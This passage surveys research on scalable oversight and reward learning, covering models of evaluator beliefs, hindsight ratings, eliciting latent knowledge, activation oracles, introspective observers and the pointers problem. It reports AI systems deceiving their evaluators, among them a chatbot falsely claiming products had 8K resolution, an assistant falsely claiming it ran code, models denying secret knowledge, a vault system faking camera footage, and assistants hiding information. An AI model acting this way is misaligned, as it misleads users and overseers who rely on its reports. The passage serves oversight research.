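Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole courses of events with beliefs about *features*, which are high-level properties such as whether a program contains a security flaw. An *ontology* is the set of things and properties in terms of which a person or a system models the world. Lang and Forré represent the evaluator's ontology as a rule, λ, that lists how strongly each feature is present in a course of events *s*. A second rule, ε, lists how strongly she believes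 each feature to be present after an observation *o*. If R(*f*) is how much she likes feature *f*, then the true return and her rating are

G(*s*) = Σ λ(*s*, *f*) R(*f*) and G_obs(*o*) = Σ ε(*o*, *f*) R(*f*),

where the sums run over the features. Because R is the same in both formulas, a learner can work it out from her ratings and her beliefs, and then apply it to what was actually there.

In one of their examples, a learner wants to learn which stories a child enjoys. The child rates four stories whose features the learner knows.

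| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Multiplying the second row by three and subtracting the fourth leaves one unit of moral lessons and a rating of −1, so each unit of moral lessons lowers the child's rating by 1. The other rows then give values of 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −2 for rule-breaking. These four ratings are enough to predict how much the child would enjoy any other story with known features.

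Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity about the return. This holds if the evaluator's beliefs *span* the true features, meaning that for every possible course of events, the list of true features is a weighted sum of the lists of features she believes she sees in various observations. If the learner knows nothing in advance about R, this condition is also necessary.

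A learner can infer an evaluator's values even if she is wrong about many of the things she rates, as long as her beliefs vary enough. Suppose a programmer values working code at 5 and a security flaw at −8. She misses a flaw in a working program and rates the program 5. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her ratings contain no information about how she values flaws, and a learner might conclude that she likes them. But if she notices a flaw in another working program and rates that program −3, the learner can infer that she values a flaw at −8 and correct her first rating from 5 to −3. To make this correction, the learner must know that the first program has a flaw and that she missed it.

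The same reasoning applies to Wentworth's pictures of possible worlds. A learner with the right belief model would attribute the low ranking of worlds with visible mass graves to the killing, so it would also rank worlds low where the killing went unreported. But the spanning condition fails for any kind of harm that evaluators never recognise.

Prior knowledge can sometimes substitute for missing feedback. If the learner knew that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, it would not need the child's rating of the third story. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption about values normative. If it were false, the learner would get wrong results with no sign of an error.

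The formulas also assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to the return, so they do not fit a donor who values sending a blanket less if the recipient already has three. The learner can handle this case by treating "a blanket for someone without one" as a separate feature, but each extra feature requires more ratings.

### Models that cover the evaluator's own

An evaluator's features are also unknown, and she might struggle to list them. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a different belief model as long as it *covers* hers, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that hers can. If the covering model is complete, any rewards in it that reproduce her ratings will give the correct returns.

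However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. A richer model is more likely to cover the evaluator's but less likely to be complete. Similarly, widening a narrow model of human choice brought back ambiguity that the narrow assumptions had removed.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator looks at the grid from below, so she sees the columns of the hand and button but not their rows. She wants the hand to be on the button when it presses, and doesn't care if the scene is rotated or reflected. A model that treats all 16 arrangements of hand and button as different covers her own model. It is also complete if the learner knows that only pressing can earn a reward and that rotating or reflecting an arrangement doesn't change its reward. Without the second assumption, the model still covers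 hers but isn't complete. The learner can't rule out that she likes a press in one arrangement and equally dislikes a press in its mirror image with the rows swapped, because the two look identical from below.

One way to guarantee covering is a *linear translation* between ontologies. Suppose an AI system represents each course of events, and each observation as the evaluator would understand it, as a long list of numbers. Its model covers hers if a single linear rule, Ψ, turns the list for any course of events into its true features, and the list for any observation into the features she believes she sees. Each of her features is then a fixed weighted sum of the system's numbers. Ψ has to exist, but nobody needs to know it. It may not exist if she cares about something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

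### Could a large AI model supply the beliefs?

Lang and Forré propose to obtain these lists of numbers from a *foundation model*, a large AI model trained on broad data, such as the ones behind chatbots. Their proposal has four steps:

1. Give a capable model the full record of what happened, and take the numbers that it computes internally as a description of the true features.
2. Give what the evaluator saw to a version of the model that shares her blind spots, and take its internal numbers as a description of her beliefs.
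3. Find a weight for each number in the second description so that the weighted sum reproduces her ratings.
4. Apply the same weights to the first description to estimate the true return.

There is some reason to expect a linear translation to exist. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of a model's internal numbers, and tools called *sparse autoencoders* can extract such concepts automatically. The capable model must also represent whatever the evaluator cares about. If she wants mathematical proofs to be correct, it must be able to distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones.

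The second step is the most speculative. If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, researchers could use the same model in both steps and withhold from it what she could not see. The method is then almost standard RLHF, but the reward model trains on the evaluator's view instead of the full record. For the care system, the reward model would train on the weekly reports that the daughter read, and only later score records that showed how her father was.

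An evaluator who sees everything but misunderstands some of it is harder to imitate. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a copy saved earlier in its training, when it was less capable. They note that the first approach may fail because models sometimes represent internally that a statement is false even while they output it as true. A model imitating a programmer who misses a security flaw may therefore still represent the flaw. The learner would then infer that she approves of flawed code, which is the mistake that modelling her beliefs was meant to correct. An earlier copy may have weaknesses that differ from a person's.

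Lang and Forré did not test the proposal, and their theory assumes that the model exactly covers the evaluator's own model. They leave to later work how much harm a nearly correct model would do. Using comparisons instead of ratings raises another problem, because comparisons determine ratings only up to a constant. With a foundation model's internal numbers, adding a constant to every rating could change the estimated returns by different amounts, and so change which policy looks best.

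### Beliefs about what the system can do

An evaluator may see everything in a clip and still be wrong about what the system would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but disastrous for a clumsy one. An evaluator who overrates the car's driving will prefer the clip of the cliff road, and training on that preference will teach a clumsy car to take it.

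Dandekar and colleagues start from the model of choice that compares each step with the best available one, and replace perfect behaviour with the behaviour the evaluator expects. In their *belief-based preference model*, the *advantage* of an action is how much better it would be to take that action and then behave as she expects than to behave as she expects from the start. The probability that she prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

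1 / (1 + exp(−α[A₁ − A₂])),

where A₁ and A₂ are the discounted sums of the advantages in each clip, and α plays the part of β.

Suppose a safe move earns 0, and a risky move leads to a point where the system will either win 1 or lose 1. An evaluator who thinks the system will win 80% of the time values the risky move at 0.6. With α = 1, she will prefer it 65% of the time. If the system actually wins only 30% of the time, the risky move is worth −0.4, so following her preference for it is worse on average than making the safe move.

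Marklund and Van Roy also allowed for people's expectations about what would follow a clip, but their aim was to separate these from people's goals. Dandekar and colleagues ask what the evaluator ought to expect. For a fixed set of comparisons, they define the ideal belief as one that leads her to give answers that yield the best policy training could produce from any set of answers. If she gives unlimited answers without mistakes and the system can learn anything, she should expect it to behave perfectly after the clip, but this is not necessarily so if the system is limited.

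They also prove that if a wrong belief makes the evaluator's estimate of the value of one action in one state differ from the ideal by δ, the trained policy's return is at most δ / (1 − γ) below the best achievable. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 2, the loss is at most 20. This limit covers the worst case, in which the system spends all its time in the state she misjudges. If it spends only 5% of its time there, with later steps weighted less, the limit falls to 1. The proof assumes that she compares single steps without making mistakes and that the system learns a separate action for each state. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so a mistake about one state could affect its behaviour in others.

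Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of an evaluator's wrong beliefs, using a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. They made the system move at random some of the time, and a simulated evaluator chose between its routes, assuming a certain probability of random moves. The table shows the average return after training.

| Evaluator's assumption | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
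|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the 10% column, where an evaluator who expected perfect behaviour did about twice as well as one who assumed the correct rate. For the system that moved at random half the time, assuming 10% was worse than assuming none, even though 10% was closer to the truth. Underrating a perfect system did more harm here than overrating one that sometimes moved at random, so the results give only modest support to the warning against assuming perfection.

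#### The driving study

To find out whether real people's beliefs about a system affect their preferences, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but in one clip of each pair it drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver on a single-lane road in one clip and waited behind in the other.

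The researchers discarded people who failed attention checks and made the groups equal in size, which left 46 people per group. They averaged each person's answers, counting only those given with the highest confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

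The study shows that a short video can shift preferences, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs about the car caused the shift, because watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants what skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 judged that those who had seen the crash wrote less favourably about its safety. But the study did not test whether the people whose opinion of the car fell furthest also changed their preferences most. Counting only the most confident answers is also risky, because the videos may have affected how confident people felt.

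Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about a system's known limits and showing them typical examples of its current behaviour before they rate it. This would change the evaluator's beliefs instead of modelling them. A company could misuse this method to steer preferences just as easily, by showing only examples of the system's best behaviour.

### When the learner cannot see the state either

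A chatbot sees only what its user types, and has to infer what the user wants, knows or feels. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner in this position. It first learns a model of how hidden states change and what observations they produce, and uses this model to update its probabilities for the hidden state after each observation. It then calculates the average features of each course of events under those probabilities, and uses them to fit a reward function to people's comparisons. An error in the model of hidden states therefore distorts the probabilities, the features and the reward in turn.

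Zolnouri and Cayci prove an upper limit on the error in the inferred reward, which has three parts:

- a sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of comparisons, N, grows;
- an error from the learner's mistaken beliefs about the hidden state;
- an error from a stabilising term that the analysis needs when those beliefs are inexact.

A hundred times as many comparisons would cut the first part of the upper limit on the error to a tenth but would not reduce the other parts. If ε is the average error in the learner's beliefs, the second and third parts are roughly proportional to √ε, so reducing ε to a quarter would halve them. This suggests that, beyond a certain point, a company would gain more from improving its model of the hidden state than from paying for more comparisons, although an upper limit does not prove that the error must remain when comparisons are plentiful.

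The result holds only if the learner's errors do not build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci require that

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

κ_P measures how little the next hidden state depends on the current one. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one at all, and 0 if some two states can never lead to the same next state. κ_Φ is 1 if observations reveal nothing about the state, and 0 if some two states never produce the same observation. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.5, and the expected error in the learner's beliefs never exceeds twice the limit for a single step.

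For a hidden fact that hardly ever changes, such as whether a plaque carries a name, κ_P is close to 0, so the condition fails unless the observations reveal almost nothing. The guarantee therefore suits a user's passing mood better than the lasting facts that people often care about most. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition may be stricter than necessary when states change slowly, so a learner might still do well.

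They also assume that the evaluator has the same observations as the learner and draws correct conclusions from them. Their result covers mistakes about the state only when the learner makes them, and the theorems of Lang and colleagues cover only the evaluator's mistakes. Neither covers the case where the daughter and the system that arranges her father's care are both wrong about how he is, in different ways.

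## Can the hidden facts be put in front of the evaluator?

The daughter could find out how her father is by flying out to see him. If she rated the care system's reports after each visit, she would mark down any with a false claim that there were no problems, and nobody would need a model of her beliefs. This remedy works only if someone can find out the hidden fact before the ratings are due, without too much expense or effort.

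### Judging after the consequences

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they have acted on it. The rating then depends on how they expect things to turn out, so a chatbot can earn a high score by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating afterwards. Real consequences can be slow or harmful, so they simulate them:

1. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
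2. A *world model*, which is another AI model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the feature the user needed.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and then rates the chatbot.
4. Training favours whatever the evaluator rated highly.

The conversation is not an input to the world model, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by describing a television falsely. It could still learn to steer users towards products that the world model overrates.

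In the main experiment, a chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 scored 0.67. A large language model acted as the evaluator. The table shows the results for one chatbot, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

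| When the evaluator rated the chatbot | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In one case, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said none had it.

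Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Right after the conversation, the two groups gave similar satisfaction ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and stayed at 3.71 for the other. Buyers could return the product, and the regret rate was 64% for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the other. People who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would not have found out.

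Waiting helps when the consequences are merely delayed. Suppose an evaluator sees *N* further steps, and rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum. Liang and colleagues prove that the part of the comparison she misses is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 if she judges at once, 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. But the proof assumes that she can see the rewards as they arrive. The owner of a television will notice the wrong resolution on the first evening, but the customer who paid for a name on a spacecraft could wait fifty years without finding out that the plaque is bare. Simulating those fifty years accurately would not help, because the simulated customer would still see only the forged photograph. A simulation could show the bare plaque, but only if the simulator had that information and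 the evaluator had reason to trust it.

### A few full checks or many partial ones?

Some facts stay hidden unless someone spends time or money to uncover them. A garage owner could glance at the brakes of every car the robot has repaired, or pay a mechanic to take apart the brakes on a few. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between cheap, unreliable judgements and expensive, accurate ones.

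The researchers trained a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about science, everyday situations and short texts. Accurate answers cost a notional $1 each, while cheap ones cost 10 cents and came from a much smaller model that was often wrong. They trained the larger model on the cheap answers first, then on the accurate ones. The table shows the best mixture of the two they found for each budget.

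| Budget | Share of cheap answers in the best mixture | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a small budget, it was best to buy only cheap answers, because the model learned almost nothing from a handful of accurate ones. Cheap answers eventually stopped helping, and accurate ones then became worth their price. When the budget covered thousands of accurate answers, there was no reason to buy cheap ones. Larger models seemed to need fewer examples of either kind, probably because they already had most of the knowledge and only had to learn what the task was.

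Mallen and Belrose also tried using the expensive checks on the questions the model was least sure about after its cheap training. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

That strategy could backfire with evaluators who judge by appearances, because they tend to make the same mistake each time. If a disguised fault looks exactly like a repair, the learner will conclude from a thousand glances that disguised brakes are fine, and it will be too confident to request the mechanic's inspection. The garage owner should probably pick at random at least some of the cars for full inspection.

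### The diamond in the vault

Sometimes no person can carry out a full check, but the AI system has the information needed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem of getting the system to report that information. Its example is a vault that holds a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's locks and other machinery. Part of it, the *predictor*, predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera.

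To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, and hope it also answered correctly in cases they could not follow.

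Two very different reporters could result. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and translates it into human concepts, which is a problem in itself. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes |
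| A thief takes it, and the camera shows an empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows a fake | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two rows with confidence, and the reporters give the same answers on those rows. The honest reporter and the human simulator therefore fit the training data equally well. If people also label some cases like the third row, and get them wrong, the human simulator fits better.

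More careful labelling does not remove the problem. Someone trustworthy could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that other people would miss, and then label the results correctly. This would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who considers every trick a person could devise. That reporter could still be fooled, because the system might later use a trick that no person could devise. Similarly, a reporter trained on the mechanic's inspections could learn to predict what the mechanic would find rather than what is wrong with the car.

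#### A proposed fix and a cautious thief

The way the two reporters calculate their answers may distinguish them even if the data cannot. The predictor works out the video last, after it has worked out what happens in the room. A direct translator can report that the diamond has gone as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, while a human simulator needs the video first. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for relying on the later stages of the predictor's calculation. They would also penalise the reporter's own calculations, so that it could not start from the earliest stages and redo the predictor's work.

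Their counterexample is a thief who first hacks the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and who will take the real one only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has represented the hacking, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is settled only later. A reporter could therefore answer "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. This rule sometimes gives an answer earlier than honest translation, so the penalty could favour it, even though it gives the wrong answer when the thief takes the diamond undetected.

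Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each fix they examined in detail, though they left some variations open. They were more hopeful about penalising long calculations, if someone could find training questions that an honest reporter would answer faster than a human simulator. They reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

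### Getting models to report what they represent

To test whether a method can extract hidden knowledge, researchers need a model whose secret they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective methods used only the models' inputs and outputs. The researchers supplied the opening words of a text for the model to continue, and its completion revealed the secret.

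An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations, the numbers that model computes on the way to its output, as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of tasks such as describing the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a passage. They then tested the oracles on Cywiński and colleagues' models, which were not part of this training.

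Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Other models followed coded instructions that they would not reveal, and the oracle was right about these 59% of the time, compared with 52%. This was a clear advance, but the oracle still missed too many secret words to be relied on to guard a diamond.

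Later work found further weaknesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, in which case it reveals nothing that a reader of the text could not have worked out. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also finds that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training.

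Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed human answers from the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes a set of activations in words, a second tries to recover the activations from the description alone, and both train to make the recovered activations match the originals. No person judges the descriptions, so this training does not directly reward saying what a person would believe. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, and automated investigators that used them did better than others at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the score measures only how well the second model recovers the activations, so a description could score well and still mislead a human reader.

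#### Training a model to answer questions about itself

Researchers can train the model itself to report the hidden facts, instead of building a separate decoder. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives the model a second persona with access to its internal states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an *observer*, a role that shares all of the assistant's internal calculations but whose job is to answer questions about the assistant. The researchers trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check by sampling the assistant's behaviour. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer reported that the code had never run.

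The researchers tested it on misconduct such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates a random case of misconduct as more suspicious than a random innocent case, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
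| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers, but without access to the assistant's calculations, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that this access helped. Training the observer also made the assistant more candid, or at least easier to catch, since the score from asking it directly rose to 0.892.

These are the best results so far on questions of this kind, but they come from a single model, and the cheating test had only 40 cases. The observer may also be predicting what the assistant tends to do instead of reading its internal states. The researchers warn against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that models learn to report faithfully on what drives their decisions long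 after they learn to make those decisions well. A model could therefore be acting on a fact it cannot yet report.

The method also depends on answers that researchers can check. They can find out whether a model ran some code, so they can reward the observer for the truth instead of for what a person would believe. They cannot do that for a theft that nobody can detect, which is the case that worried Christiano and colleagues. An observer trained on questions researchers can check would also have to answer truthfully when they can't, and nobody has tested whether it does.

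Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested in a small case whether good behaviour carries over to a better evaluator. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, and the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied. Each prompt stated how easily the model's evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers tested the model with prompts stating that the evaluator could not be swayed, which it had never seen in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without information about how easily its evaluator could be swayed.

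Three of the nine training runs failed, however, and the task was easier than it sounds. Correcting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5. Honesty already earned more whenever the evaluator was hard to sway, so the model only had to continue the pattern. The researchers also had to know how biased each evaluator was, which is often unclear when the relevant facts are hidden.

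### When a helpful assistant hides things

The fake diamond benefits the thief, but an assistant might also hide things for a person's own good. An *assistance game* is a model of a person and an AI assistant who share one reward function, which only the person knows at first. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which each side sees only part of the state. An assistant *interferes* with the person's observations if it chooses an action that gives her less information than another available action with otherwise the same effects.

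In the simplest case, the best assistant reveals the failures that RLHF can train a system to hide. Suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, which is worth 0. If the assistant leaves the error log off, the experiment is worth −0.5 to her on average, so she does nothing. If it switches the log on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant's reward depends on what she does after reading the log, so it does best by switching the log on.

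Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if the person can see everything it sees and responds to its policy in the best way. They also find three situations in which the best assistant does interfere.

Suppose a person asks an assistant for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. There are six, but only two work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. If she picks from the full list, she has a one in three chance of success. If the assistant can't tell her which versions work, it can still ensure that she succeeds by deleting the other four from the list. The shorter list hides what is available, but she can infer from it which versions work if she knows the assistant's rule for deleting them. If the assistant can send her a message, it can leave the list alone and tell her which versions to choose. Emmons and colleagues prove that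 an assistant that can communicate everything it sees never needs to interfere with a person's observations for this reason.

An assistant might mislead a person in order to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer has fast graphics chips and only a little which company made its ordinary processor. Neither computer has graphics chips, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. An assistant that will later have to choose for her could make one of them appear to have graphics chips, and learn the stronger preference from her response. Letting the assistant send her messages is not enough to prevent this, because the assistant needs information from her. If she can also send messages back, the assistant can ask her and has no need to mislead her. In practice, it might still have a reason to do so if it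 had hundreds of decisions to make and she was tired of questions.

**The person makes mistakes.** A person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual would tell her which is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary helps because she often chooses wrongly when she knows that only 1 is at stake, but nearly always chooses correctly when she knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average. A channel does not help here, because neither side has private information to send. The result relies on the Boltzmann formula, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it on real people.

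They did simulate a person choosing among five products. Each product had two qualities. She could see one, and the assistant could sometimes see the other. The assistant could remove products from her view. When it had no information of its own, every removal made her worse off on average. The more it knew, the more products it was worth removing. But each removal also wasted something she knew and the assistant did not, so it was usually best to stop early. If she chose almost at random, however, it was best to leave her only one product.

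An assistant that withholds information is therefore not necessarily working against the person, so withholding is a poor test of its goals. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they are interfering and let users override them. They expect some interference even from assistants that can send messages, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. They also assume in their theorems that the assistant already shares the person's goals. If training had instead produced something like the human simulator, the daughter would learn from its messages only what she would have concluded from the weekly reports.

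## What if the thing valued has no counterpart in a better model of the world?

The daughter's father is either well or ill, whatever she believes. But someone who wants ghosts to be happy, as in *The Pointers Problem*, may care about something that does not exist.

Suppose a woman burns incense in a brazier every evening at a shrine to her dead grandmother. She thinks this keeps her grandmother's ghost content, and that the house creaks at night when the ghost is restless. Her AI assistant has a better model of the house, and that model contains no ghost. The timbers creak when they are damp, and the brazier's heat dries them.

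The *pointers problem* is how to say what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables a person's values refer to. To the woman, her grandmother's mood feels like a fact she could learn more about, not a variable in a model. Wentworth asks what, if anything, such a variable points to, and how to define "corresponds" precisely enough for an AI system to use.

Many variables in people's models of the world correspond to something real. Trees grow all over the Earth, and examining one gives information about the others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern. People also have a clear concept of a perpetual motion machine, but probably nothing real matches it.

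### The dilemma, premise by premise

Wentworth's argument has four premises:

1. The woman's utility function takes variables in her own model as inputs, including her grandmother's mood.
2. She wants those variables really to be as she hopes, whatever she believes about them.
3. Her model is partly wrong, so plans based on it will often fail.
4. A more accurate model may have no variable for her grandmother's mood, which leaves her utility function without one of its inputs.

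The assistant will predict badly if it plans with her model, but if it plans with the better one, it cannot work out how good the results are for her. Steinhardt warned about misspecification in a learner's model of a person, which designers can improve. Here the person's own model is misspecified, and designers can't choose it.

The experience machine studies support the second premise, at least for most people. Several readers of Wentworth's essay doubted that the rest posed a problem. If there are no ghosts, nothing the assistant does can make one happier, so the ghost's happiness cancels out of every decision, as the happiness of unreachable strangers did, and the assistant can still pursue everything else the woman wants. One reader pointed out that a person can want any ghosts that exist to be happy while being sure that none do.

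Abram Demski, the alignment researcher from whom Wentworth took the problem's name, responded with a harder version of the example. Suppose the woman and almost everyone she knows think that they should be honest, work hard and never harm a relative because this pleases their ancestors. Most of what she would say about right and wrong then involves ghosts, so removing ghosts from the model affects those judgements as well as the shrine.

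The same problem arises with more ordinary things than ghosts, such as depression. People usually think of depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Demski imagines an assistant that models each of these problems separately. It might treat them better than any doctor could, yet it would have no variable for depression, which is what people want cured. It would be a bad mistake for the assistant to instead try to convince people that they were cured.

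Demski also questions whether the assistant should replace the woman's beliefs with its own, as the third premise suggests. If an AI system believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, its plans would alarm her even if it had her values exactly right. But if she trusts the assistant's methods, her own way of learning from evidence will lead her to accept its conclusions. The assistant could therefore adopt her *prior*, the probabilities she assigns before seeing any evidence, without having to keep her present opinions.

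This is a good answer for someone who reasons perfectly, but real people don't, and some readers were horrified by the idea of a powerful system with human beliefs. Demski means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, but nobody knows how to write that prior down.

#### Does the assistant already have the concept?

Another reader disputed the fourth premise, arguing that a capable AI system will understand English, so people can pick out the right variables in its model by describing what they mean. The reader imagined a human and an alien who talk until they agree completely on what happiness is. If the alien still doesn't care about human happiness, it has the concept but lacks the motive, which is a different problem from a child's belief in ghosts.

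Wentworth replied that both cases belong to the pointers problem. A matching variable in the system's model makes a pointer possible, but someone still has to find that variable and build a training signal that refers to it. Suppose an AI system receives a reward whenever a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it if the system designs a fusion generator. The system's model may represent exactly what the person wants, and the system may still produce a design with harmful side effects that the person notices only after pressing the button.

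The two cases need different remedies. A better training signal, or a reliable way to elicit what the system knows, would help with the generator but not with the ghost, because the system has no hidden fact about the grandmother's mood to report.

### Matching an old model to a new one

An artificial agent can face the woman's difficulty with its own goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to states of its model of the world, and which then replaces that model with a better one. The old goal may have no clear meaning in the new model, a problem he calls an *ontological crisis*. For example, programmers might define a target temperature by the movement of atoms, and the agent might then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects. The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal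 in terms of the agent's sense data, but then the agent might pursue it by tampering with its sensors.

De Blanc's solution is a map, φ, that gives each state of the new model a set of probabilities over the states of the old one. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) U₀(*o*),

where *s* is a state of the new model and the sum runs over the old states *o*. To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, and tests the pair as follows:

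1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate that prediction back into the new model.
4. Measure how far it differs from what the new model predicts directly.

The method repeats this for every state and action, does the same starting from the old model, and compares what the two models predict the agent will see. A computer then adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

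De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs matched each end with the same end in the old model, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle place roughly equally with the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

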